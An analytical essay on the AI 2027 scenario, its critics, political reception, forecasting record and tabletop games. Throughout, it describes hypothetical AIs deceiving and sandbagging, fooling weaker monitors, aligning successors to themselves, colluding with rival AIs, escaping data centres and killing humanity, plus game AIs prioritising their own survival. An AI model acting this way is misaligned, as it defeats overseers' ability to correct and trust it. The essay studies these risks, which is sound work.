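Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, while OpenBrain believes that Agent-5 will follow the Spec. Agent-4 can do most of this in the open because the research is nearly the same whether the new model will serve OpenBrain or Agent-4. When people ask about the rest, it pretends that the work is too complicated for them. About ten human alignment specialists, helped by weaker AIs, have to keep up with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed. Agent-4 eventually understands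 its own mind well enough to rewrite much of it as orderly code, which produces Agent-5 in November 2027.

The company is reassured that its older models still monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up with it, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also supplies a tool for reading AIs' thoughts that gives the right answer in every test case, then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee takes this as growing evidence of safety and gives Agent-5 more freedom.

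By now DeepCent is three months behind. China's General Secretary fears that America could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also scared him with their own arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President agrees with them. America is ahead of China, but neither the President nor OpenBrain's leaders control the AI that put it there.

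Over the next few months, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior government officials. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to gain power by being useful. It mostly obeys the rules, trades favours and slants its advice a little. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid giving Agent-5 hypnotic powers of persuasion, and argue that the plot would hold even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. To most of them it seems a wonderful time, because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

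In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons. China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. The two AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans, but each government believes it is arming against the other. The arms race gives the AIs the physical presence they lacked. Both countries set aside special economic zones where AI directs the factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

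In 2029, the two governments step back from war and sign a treaty to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a new AI that the old ones design together and whose goal is supposed to be for both countries to flourish. Inspectors watch each side swap its chips and can confirm that the new ones run Consensus-1, but they can't verify its goals. Leaders and the public see the treaty as a diplomatic triumph, but it is actually a compromise between two misaligned AIs to avoid fighting each other.

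People then enjoy about a year of prosperity. Diseases and poverty disappear, and each week without a betrayal makes the sceptics less credible. Consensus-1 waits because delay makes its success more certain. By 2030, it needs the land where people live for its factories. In the middle of that year it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Consensus-1 keeps scans of the victims' brains. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this is strict loss of control, although people had unknowingly lost control more than two years earlier.

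### The slowdown ending

The slowdown starts when the committee locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, while leaving Agent-4 running. The copies must then message each other in English, which weaker AIs can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside specialists, giving it five times the expertise it had before. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same detailed questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. The team discovers that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read AI minds and was hiding the method so that it could align Agent-5 to itself. This discovery persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

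Its replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English. It is still misaligned, because its training was much the same, but people can read its plans before it carries them out. The team then trains a series of models, reading each one's thoughts to see which goals the training produced. By January 2028 this leads to Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.

The delay erodes OpenBrain's lead. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent is closing the gap. In November 2027, the President tries to protect the lead by using the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry. He closes the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December, but OpenBrain now has five times as much computing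 power and gradually pulls ahead again.

In the invented example in the opening section, a leader that slowed down alone lost to its rival. OpenBrain avoids this because America has so much computing power in reserve. A leader without that reserve would face a much harder choice, like the one DeepCent faces. DeepCent's staff have heard about Agent-4 and suspect that their own model is misaligned too, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. China's leaders give in to wishful thinking and choose a quick fix that seems convincing to everyone in the room, so OpenBrain's caution has not made DeepCent's AI safer.

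The slowdown does not last either. In February 2028, Safer-3 sets out several strategies, including a compromise with China that would allow more time for safety. The President chooses to race for victory instead. Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April. Experts disagree about whether it is aligned, and AIs have written most of the evidence that it is. Some staff beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on. The leaders take much the same kind of gamble as in the race ending, but with better evidence, and this time it succeeds.

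Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts this and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick but agree to run some American tests themselves. DeepCent-2, which has long been in charge of security at the Chinese data centres, passes them.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits that it cares nothing for China and wants resources to pursue its research forever. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, and that DeepCent-2 will let America overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. As in the race ending, they enforce the deal with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, running on new chips. A public peace treaty serves as a decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House,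 while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. China loses the race because it has lost control of its own AI. Around 2030, protests break out in China, its AIs sabotage the crackdown, and the government falls in a bloodless coup.

After the American companies merge, the winners are the members of the Oversight Committee: five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The committee lets the 2028 election go ahead more or less fairly, and the Vice President wins. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement could last. They consider two outcomes plausible. The committee could hand its power back to democratic institutions, perhaps because some members exposed a plot by others, or it could use the AIs to end democracy and rule indefinitely. In this ending, "aligned" AIs do what the committee wants, so everybody else's future depends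 on those 10 to 20 people.

### Would it happen like this?

Agent-4 has to make a more capable AI, Agent-5, share its goals, which OpenBrain failed to do with Agent-4. In an online response to the scenario, a reader who writes as Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 could do this in about a month. Gatlen intuitively estimates a 7.4% chance that it would succeed well enough and a 21.3% chance that it would think it had. If it did not think so, it might stall, since a disloyal Agent-5 would threaten it as well. In that case, Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance that its stalling or sabotage would cause a delay of at least three months. These estimates imply about a 46% chance of such a delay from this cause alone.

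Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a difficult technical problem but think Agent-4 has advantages over people. It is better at AI research than any human, has hundreds of thousands of copies, and can build copies of itself into the new design. It also postpones the hardest question, what exactly it values, by giving Agent-5 the simpler task of protecting Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a note that aligning a successor might prove difficult.

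Gatlen's objection is a good reason to doubt the timetable. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because if Agent-4 fails, Agent-5 will have goals that neither Agent-4 nor OpenBrain intended. A delay would give the safety team more time to find proof, but it would also let DeepCent catch up, and the committee had carried on because it feared this.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks Agent-4 would be bolder than the scenario suggests. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he argues that it would escape its data centres and set up a dead man's switch in case anyone shut it down, because it would have read *AI 2027* and seen how vulnerable it was. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-4 could escape but that the risk of detection would outweigh the benefits. They admit they could be wrong,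 partly because escaped copies could act faster without human approval. If Harms is right, his point weakens the slowdown ending more than the race ending, since locking the shared memory and shutting Agent-4 down would no longer be enough to stop it.

The deal between the American and Chinese AIs is also doubtful. Gatlen thinks there is about a 70% chance that the weaker AI could do enough damage to make a bargain worthwhile if there were no obstacles to bargaining. But if Agent-5 is much more intelligent than DeepCent-2, the weaker AI can't easily check that their joint successor will treat it fairly, and blending two sets of values may be extremely hard. Gatlen suggests they might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 the winner, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 the winner. A lottery with an 80% chance for Agent-5 and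 20% for DeepCent-2 would double each AI's chance of winning, though someone would still have to make the loser delete itself.

To enforce the deal, Kokotajlo and colleagues have both sides replace their chips in stages. If one side breaks the deal at 30% conversion, it has to fight its rival's whole system and the converted 30% of its own, so cheating gets more dangerous as conversion proceeds. This works well against a party that backs out, but not against one that hides a flaw in the design of Consensus-1. For that, they assume that by then the AIs will know how to align a superintelligence to whatever they choose, including a treaty. MIRI's Harms also expects that superintelligences could design a successor that divides the resources fairly.

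If the AIs couldn't cooperate, the race ending would have to end differently, perhaps with a war between them. People would not necessarily fare better, because they had lost control of both AIs before the treaty. The slowdown ending depends more on the AIs' bargain, which lets America avoid a war with China and later bring down the Chinese government.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises the scenario's account of human extinction for giving only one side the benefits of superhuman technology. He thinks the biological attack is far from certain to succeed, because a world that can cure ageing by 2029 should have much better defences against disease. By 2030 in the story, however, Consensus-1 runs the factories and has captured the governments that would have to organise those defences. Buterin's objection is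 strongest if some capable AIs remain outside Consensus-1's control, which the scenario largely rules out by following a single AI company in each country.

Gatlen and Harms both criticise that choice because they expect several American companies to stay close together as staff change jobs and ideas spread. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, which is a large gap in ability when progress is as fast as it is in the story. Gatlen replies that DeepCent has somehow stayed close. Theft and government backing partly explain this, but rivals in the same city as OpenBrain might find it at least as easy to keep up. If more companies shared the lead, a vote by one committee would decide much less.

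Harms says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, and expects that a country that went back to a weaker model would be overtaken. He thinks that if both countries paused, some developers would move their projects abroad and both governments would cheat.

Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept that the slowdown ending needs luck. They say it rests on optimistic technical assumptions and needs virtuous people to win the struggles for power. The committee has to vote the right way and not seize power, Agent-4 must not escape, the alignment team has to succeed within about three months, and China has to refrain from war. If each of these five conditions had an independent 70% chance (an invented number), all five would be met only 17% of the time. The race ending also includes many specific events,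 but people might still lose control if several of them didn't happen, for example if Agent-5 arrived late or the treaty failed.

AI 2027 includes a slowdown ending partly to provoke more optimistic people into describing what success would look like. It says that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like this ending. But it concludes from private conversations with staff at the leading companies that most don't expect to need a slowdown, because they think their AIs will be aligned in the first place.

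## What readers took from AI 2027

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks of its release in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and 166,000 people watched two of them discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Some readers concluded that the leader in an AI race should slow down because it may lose control of what it builds. Others concluded that America should race harder because China is close behind, and still others thought the scenario's premises were too weak to guide policy.

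### JD Vance

The most powerful known reader of AI 2027 is the US Vice President, JD Vance. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario on his podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). A few days later he interviewed Vance in Rome, as Catholic News Agency (2025) reported. Vance hadn't heard the Kokotajlo episode, but said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

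He also said he was "worried about this stuff", just after listing chatbots that hook lonely teenagers, the end of secure bank accounts, and AI disrupting communications from space. This comes from an automatic transcript of the episode, Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. He didn't mention AIs with goals of their own. He expected AI to make most workers more productive rather than replace them, and compared it to the cash machine, which didn't put bank tellers out of work. That is a far slower change than the one in AI 2027.

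Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He hoped the Pope would provide the moral leadership that he thought the American government was not equipped to give.

Vance had read AI 2027, but he answered the question about a pause much as the Oversight Committee's majority does in the race ending. Both mistakenly assume that Beijing would control whatever AI it built.

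*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* takes the Vance interview as proof that the scenario failed, if its purpose was to make the White House consider a pause. One commenter called this uncharitable, arguing that Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was a big success that the vice president didn't reject a pause outright. Someone replied that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, they will choose beating China every time. The interview can't settle this argument, since nobody knows what Vance would have said before he read AI 2027.

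Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck, in an interview reported by The Blaze, that America was probably 12 months to two years ahead of China in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead is only two months. A leader ahead by a year or more would have time for a long pause for safety work, but Vance drew the opposite conclusion, saying that America was "not very far ahead at all" and might never regain its lead if China caught up.

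A real AI model may have affected Vance more than AI 2027 did. *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (Pethokoukis, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its hacking ability, had rattled him.

### Other politicians, and readers in China

Members of Congress were discussing the same dangers by June 2025. At a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He then immediately warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to the U.S. Congress (2025) transcript. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he also said nobody should release American or Chinese AI until they know it is safe. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any state, including the United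 States, might lose control of its AI. Neither cited AI 2027 in these remarks, and their concerns could have come from many other sources.

In January 2026, a member of the British House of Lords asked how the government was preparing for the risks "highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". The minister replied that the AI Security Institute was studying frontier AI and working with partners abroad, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When another member asked for a timetable for laws on AGI and superintelligence, the minister defended the existing approach of leaving AI to each sector's regulators. AI 2027 came up as a general warning, and no one in the exchange discussed its argument about racing.

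Many Chinese readers saw an edited version of AI 2027. Within a day of its release, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan published an article about it, which also ran on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper. The article's timeline left out every event involving China, but kept the AI's rise to power and the warning that people would have only months left to control their future. Other posts had similar cuts. It isn't clear whether writers, editors or officials made these cuts, and the original website remained accessible in China. Someone who saw only the edited timeline would learn that AI might escape human control, but not that a race between two governments helped cause this in the scenario.

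People on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussed the original more freely. A thread about it had more than 155,000 views within days. Many contributors complained that it made China the villain, and some called it semi-science fiction written to influence American policy. One questioned its assumptions about how hard alignment is. One of the most faithful summaries, on a site for programmers, described both endings and explained how competition leads both countries to neglect safety. That summary called AI 2027 science fiction and had 24 views two weeks later. Most of these reactions date from the first four days and come from bloggers and ordinary users, so they are weak evidence of what China's leaders think.

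### Slow down, race harder or ignore it

The case for slowing down is that a lead is worthless to a country that can't control its AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote AI 2027, add in the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that racing might not even preserve the lead. They think that if an American company soon trains an AI that outperforms all human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Axios' *First look* reports that the team's later scenario, AI 2040, recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

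This argument is much stronger for a joint slowdown than for a unilateral one. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, is uneasy even about a joint one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he describes a year or two of near despair, because an uncontrolled race seemed likely to end in oligarchy or extinction, but attempts to hold back technology usually go badly too. He came to favour a slowdown that still delivers cures and economic growth quickly, provided each country can check what the other is doing.

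Readers who want to race harder can also find support in AI 2027. OpenBrain can slow down because America has a reserve of computing power. A reader could reasonably conclude that the world is safest when a careful American company is well ahead, so America should build up its lead now and use it for safety later.

SE Gyges thinks the plot makes this conclusion almost unavoidable. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only American AI is ever aligned, so making AI safe and ensuring that America wins become the same task. S.K., SE Gyges' opponent in the exchange, replies that what matters is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, whoever builds it. The race ending supports S.K., since the American lead saves no one. A reader who wants to justify racing must also believe that the leader will stop in time, which OpenBrain does in only one of the two endings.

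Some readers question how far ahead America would be. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thinks the scenario underrates China's chance of catching up or overtaking, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that many people agree with him. They later published a post explaining why they expect America to win. If the critics are right, those who want to win the race have more reason to hurry, but neither country would have much lead time to use for safety work.

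The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known advocate of ignoring the scenario. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he compares its style to a thriller's. After Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that America had built its policy and much of its economy around speculation. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was angry about the change. Marcus accepts that events could unfold as AI 2027 describes but thinks it very unlikely. Any story this detailed is very unlikely, so this is little evidence about the chance of losing control of AI in some other way.

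AI 2027 estimates that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI, and about one year with AIs doing the research. Steve Newman's more specific objection is that a single bottleneck could prevent this speedup. If 5% of the work couldn't go any faster, the whole process could speed up at most 20-fold, however quickly AIs did the rest. Ryan Greenblatt answers that once AIs outperform the best human researchers at everything, people are no longer the bottleneck for any task. He concedes that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still matter a great deal. He guesses that AIs with much better judgement could learn over 100 times as much from the same computers, but nobody has tested this.

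Outside events could also cause delays. A writer called Yitzi published an alternative timeline in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that they left these shocks out because each is unlikely, but that at least one probably will happen. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be 66%. The likelihood of some such delay is partly why their median forecasts were later than 2027.

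The AI 2027 team may disagree with some sceptics less than it seems. The team has published a post on its common ground with people who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, as earlier inventions did.

### Could the story help to make itself true?

AI 2027 says in a footnote that its writers are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the scenario doesn't happen. Critics worry that it could still affect readers in two unintended ways.

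One criticism of AI 2027 is that it encourages the race. SE Gyges says the thriller plot about China overwhelms the message about safety. Marcus calls such scenarios practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is close. Some Zhihu users responded to the scenario by urging Beijing to be more hawkish towards the United States. But American politicians were talking about an AI race with China long before AI 2027, so it would be hard to isolate its influence on them.

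The other worry is that AIs will learn to misbehave by reading about AIs that misbehave. Language models are first trained to predict huge amounts of text, including stories and blog posts about AI. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* argues that a model trained on text about powerful AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. It calls for experiments to measure the effect and for AI companies to act quickly if it is real.

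The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the later stages of training shape a model's values much more than the text it was first trained on. In these later stages, developers reward the model for good behaviour and for solving problems. Claude, for instance, behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, although the internet is full of stories about murderous robots. The project expects the later stages to matter even more in future, because companies will spend a larger share of their computing power on them.

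Its main evidence is an Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude constantly games its tests, and another on documents reporting that it never does. The first version cheated more on a difficult task. But even simple further training in how to behave removed most of the difference.

Another experiment gives more reason for concern. Researchers trained models from scratch on varying amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers added a great deal of text, so the experiment doesn't show that one more story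 would make any difference.

The AI Futures Project also makes this last point, and calls its own writing a drop in the ocean. It adds that if bad examples harm models, good ones should help, as the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment suggests. Companies could also remove stories about misaligned AI from training text. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains that such filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the harmful examples. Labelling some of them as bad may work better, because the model can learn to recognise others like them.

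A reader of the project's post suggested that an AI might fall back on characters it had read about when it faced a situation unlike anything in its later training, such as deciding, as a superintelligence, whether to obey its makers. The project admits in a note that if AI 2027 proved eerily accurate, an AI might even identify with the one in the story, though it doesn't expect the scenario to be that accurate. It also says that anyone who switches on a superintelligence whose behaviour depends on such accidents has already failed. That is a good reason to work on alignment, but the stories could still make that work harder.

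### The forecasting record

In their first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so progress that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%. They graded their own work, but they published the individual predictions and results so that others could check them.

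| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company by June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| AI agents that work as personal assistants but struggle to gain wide use | Correct |

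AI 2027 places the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. AI 2027 reaches that level five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a chance of under 4%. They now expect an AI that outperforms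 all human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

The two findings can both be right. The 65% and 75% figures are averages over many measures, including test scores and revenue, while the five months refer only to how much AI is speeding up its own development. The November estimate is also less certain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. Still, the estimate badly weakens Marcus's claim that the scenario's dates were a fantasy.

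These results test the timeline, not the endings. Fast progress means a company might have to decide about an AI like Agent-4 sooner, but it doesn't show that the AI would be misaligned, that the company would keep using it, or that people could regain control. The endings also have problems that test scores can't resolve. The researcher Wei Dai, for example, asked why Agent-4 doesn't act when it could see that OpenBrain was about to catch it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be poor at company politics, or that the committee might lock Agent-4's shared memory before Agent-4 heard of the decision, but he accepted that readers could count the problem against the slowdown ending.

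### A real pause

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its best models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers, and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

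OpenBrain's committee faced a harder decision than OpenAI did. OpenAI was responding to a specific event, while the committee had only ambiguous signs that Agent-4 was plotting. OpenAI could also deal with the immediate problem by improving its containment, regardless of why the model had gone onto the internet. The committee had no way to repair Agent-4's goals, so stopping meant giving up its best AI and building another.

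OpenAI also lost much less progress than OpenBrain would have. With research running 50 times faster than usual, OpenBrain would lose about 18 months of ordinary progress in an 11-day halt. If OpenAI was moving at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, it lost about three weeks. OpenAI's pause therefore shows that a company in a close race will sometimes stop when the problem is clear and the delay is short. It is much weaker evidence that the same company would stop for months because it suspected a problem.

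OpenAI's next step also resembled the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes, in which work resumes under closer monitoring. That compromise could be reasonable for today's models if people can still contain them. In AI 2027 it fails because Agent-4 is more capable than the systems monitoring it.

The government's role also differed. In AI 2027, officials sit on the committee that decides whether to keep using Agent-4. After an earlier incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the White House was monitoring the situation, according to a report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. Such a law would give the government a clear right to stop an AI like Agent-4, but officials would still have to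 decide whether to stop it based on inconclusive evidence, with a Chinese company close behind.

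## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, with a player as the AI

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise that starts partway through the AI 2027 scenario and leaves the ending to the players. One player plays the AI, whose goals are set by dice roll. The players representing governments and companies have to infer those goals from the AI's behavior.

This exercise makes the safety roll at the start rather than at the end, as Intelligence Rising does, so a misaligned AI can be active from the first round. The humans may notice the misalignment, miss it, or turn against an aligned AI.

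### How a game runs

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for eight to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Players take roles such as the US president, China, or the head of the leading AI company. Some games also have a player for Europe and one for the AI safety community.

Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy. The AI Futures Project starts there because this is the last point in its story that it considers anything like a robust prediction. It thinks no AI company is likely to become secure enough in the near future to keep China out, and that governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody automates the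 work of a research engineer. From then on, it expects governments to consider extreme moves. The theft and the close race are therefore premises of the exercise.

Each 30-minute round represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable, including at training its successors. The organisers set the default pace in advance from AI 2027, which has superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027. That gives the players about nine months, or an hour and a half of play if each round represents three months. Anyone who wants a treaty has to propose it, negotiate it and find a way to check compliance in that time. Players can change the timetable, and in at least one game they paused AI development.

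A dice roll determines the AI's goals, which can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. In one game, for example, the AI wanted humanity to flourish, as its developers intended, but also had a short-sighted tendency to cheat for rewards. The organisers use dice because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the values of the first powerful AIs will depend partly on luck. The player who rolls knows the result, but in at least some games the others don't, which puts them in much the same position as OpenBrain's committee.

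### Steven Adler's roll

In June 2025, Steven Adler wrote in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, about an afternoon he spent playing the AI in the exercise. About a dozen people took part, including players in the roles of the president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the game, and the players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security.

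Adler's dice roll turned out badly for the humans. His AI wasn't evil, but he had to play it as putting its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if the two ever conflicted.

An AI like this could be hard to tell from an aligned one for most of a game. While its owners want to keep it running, it can protect itself by being useful, so it has little reason to do bad research or give bad advice. Its goals conflict with theirs when somebody proposes to switch it off or replace it, which they would want to do if they discovered it was misaligned. A close race makes such a proposal less likely, because the leader can't easily spare its best AI. The humans might then see only good behaviour until they most needed the AI to accept being switched off or replaced.

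Adler valued the role because it showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. He titled his account *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Before the game, he already shared the organisers' view that nobody knows how to control an AI's values.

### A worried America and a worried China

Another participant has described two variants in which one government was unusually worried about AI takeover and unusually competent. In the first, the American government played this role and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government played it, and considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real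 life, and the AIs won easily.

According to the participant, this is because China has much less leverage. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks fail, it can keep racing and probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China can expect to lose if talks fail, so in the first game it was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

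The invented payoffs from the opening section show why American concern about misalignment does more to make a deal possible than Chinese concern does. Suppose the American government thinks racing carries a 10% risk of misalignment. It then values racing at 90 and a joint slowdown at 76, so China would have to offer something worth at least 14 to make a deal attractive. China, as the likely loser, values an American race at 36 and the slowdown at 76. It badly wants the deal but may have nothing worth 14 to offer, in which case it would have to persuade the Americans that the risk is higher. If the Americans put the risk at 50%, they would value racing at only 50 and want the deal themselves, and they could easily get China to agree.

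In the second game, even if China had been ahead on safety and had put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it would have been no closer to an agreement, because it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about takeover. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier, and he wanted to try the variant again. But nine months is a short time to do this, and a different starting date might have given China better prospects.

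The two games contrast sharply, but each version was played only once. Different people may have filled the roles, and the dice may have produced a more dangerous AI the second time. The argument about leverage is plausible without the games, since it follows from what each side stands to lose. The games add an example of players, including the hypothetical Brazilians, who felt that pressure and gave in to it.

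### How the AIs won

The AI in Optimal China strongly wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for outrageous behaviour, which the AI wouldn't have shown. The participant knew of no good real-world tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and thought this was because realistic test situations are hard to build.

Persuasion can decide a game early, when the AI is very good at it but not yet superhuman. By then every important president, minister and chief executive needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs can exploit any quarrel between these leaders. Persuasion can also undo a safeguard that seems to be working. An AI with somewhat bad values might obey its written rules and let people correct it, but also influence the people who write the rules. They may then revise the rules to suit its values, and its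 obedience would no longer protect anyone.

The players used OpenAI's real Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, as their reference for those rules. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow it, the AI put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, second. During a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote that prompt. A government could have a lead over its rival and an obedient AI, and still lose control of events to whoever was writing the prompt.

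The distribution of computing power also mattered. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which all had essentially the same instructions, made up about 20% of the world's AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The public also had advanced AIs for part of the game, but these didn't change the outcome much.

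At one point non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. To use invented numbers, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan makes four more a month, it adds 4% in a month. If missiles destroy 60 units, the same production adds 10%. An attack meant to slow AI down can therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

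### AIs that refused

AI players haven't always helped to speed up the race. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned but declined to start a runaway cycle of self-improvement because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. Gatlen had raised this possibility about Agent-4.

It isn't clear how often real AIs would be so cautious. A misaligned AI might reason, as governments do, that some other company's AI will go ahead if it refuses. Training may also favour AIs that believe their alignment methods will work, since that belief makes them more productive researchers. But people hurry partly because they aren't sure the danger is real, and an AI that thinks more clearly might be surer. It might also find it easier to agree on restraint with other AIs. Even then the restraint could be brief, because an AI only slightly smarter than its makers might work out how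 to align a successor with itself, and would then have no reason to wait.

In another game, the Western side's AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western governments tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its best). This horrified the other Western players, who assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

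The humans' suspicion was reasonable. Agent-4 also sandbags in AI 2027. Agent-4 hides this, while the AI in the game admitted it, but a scheming AI might also admit it to seem honest. The humans had misjudged the AI's goals, and in a race such a false alarm would be harmful because the leader might replace an aligned AI with a worse one. But they were partly right, because an AI that decides for itself how much of its ability its owners may use isn't under their control.

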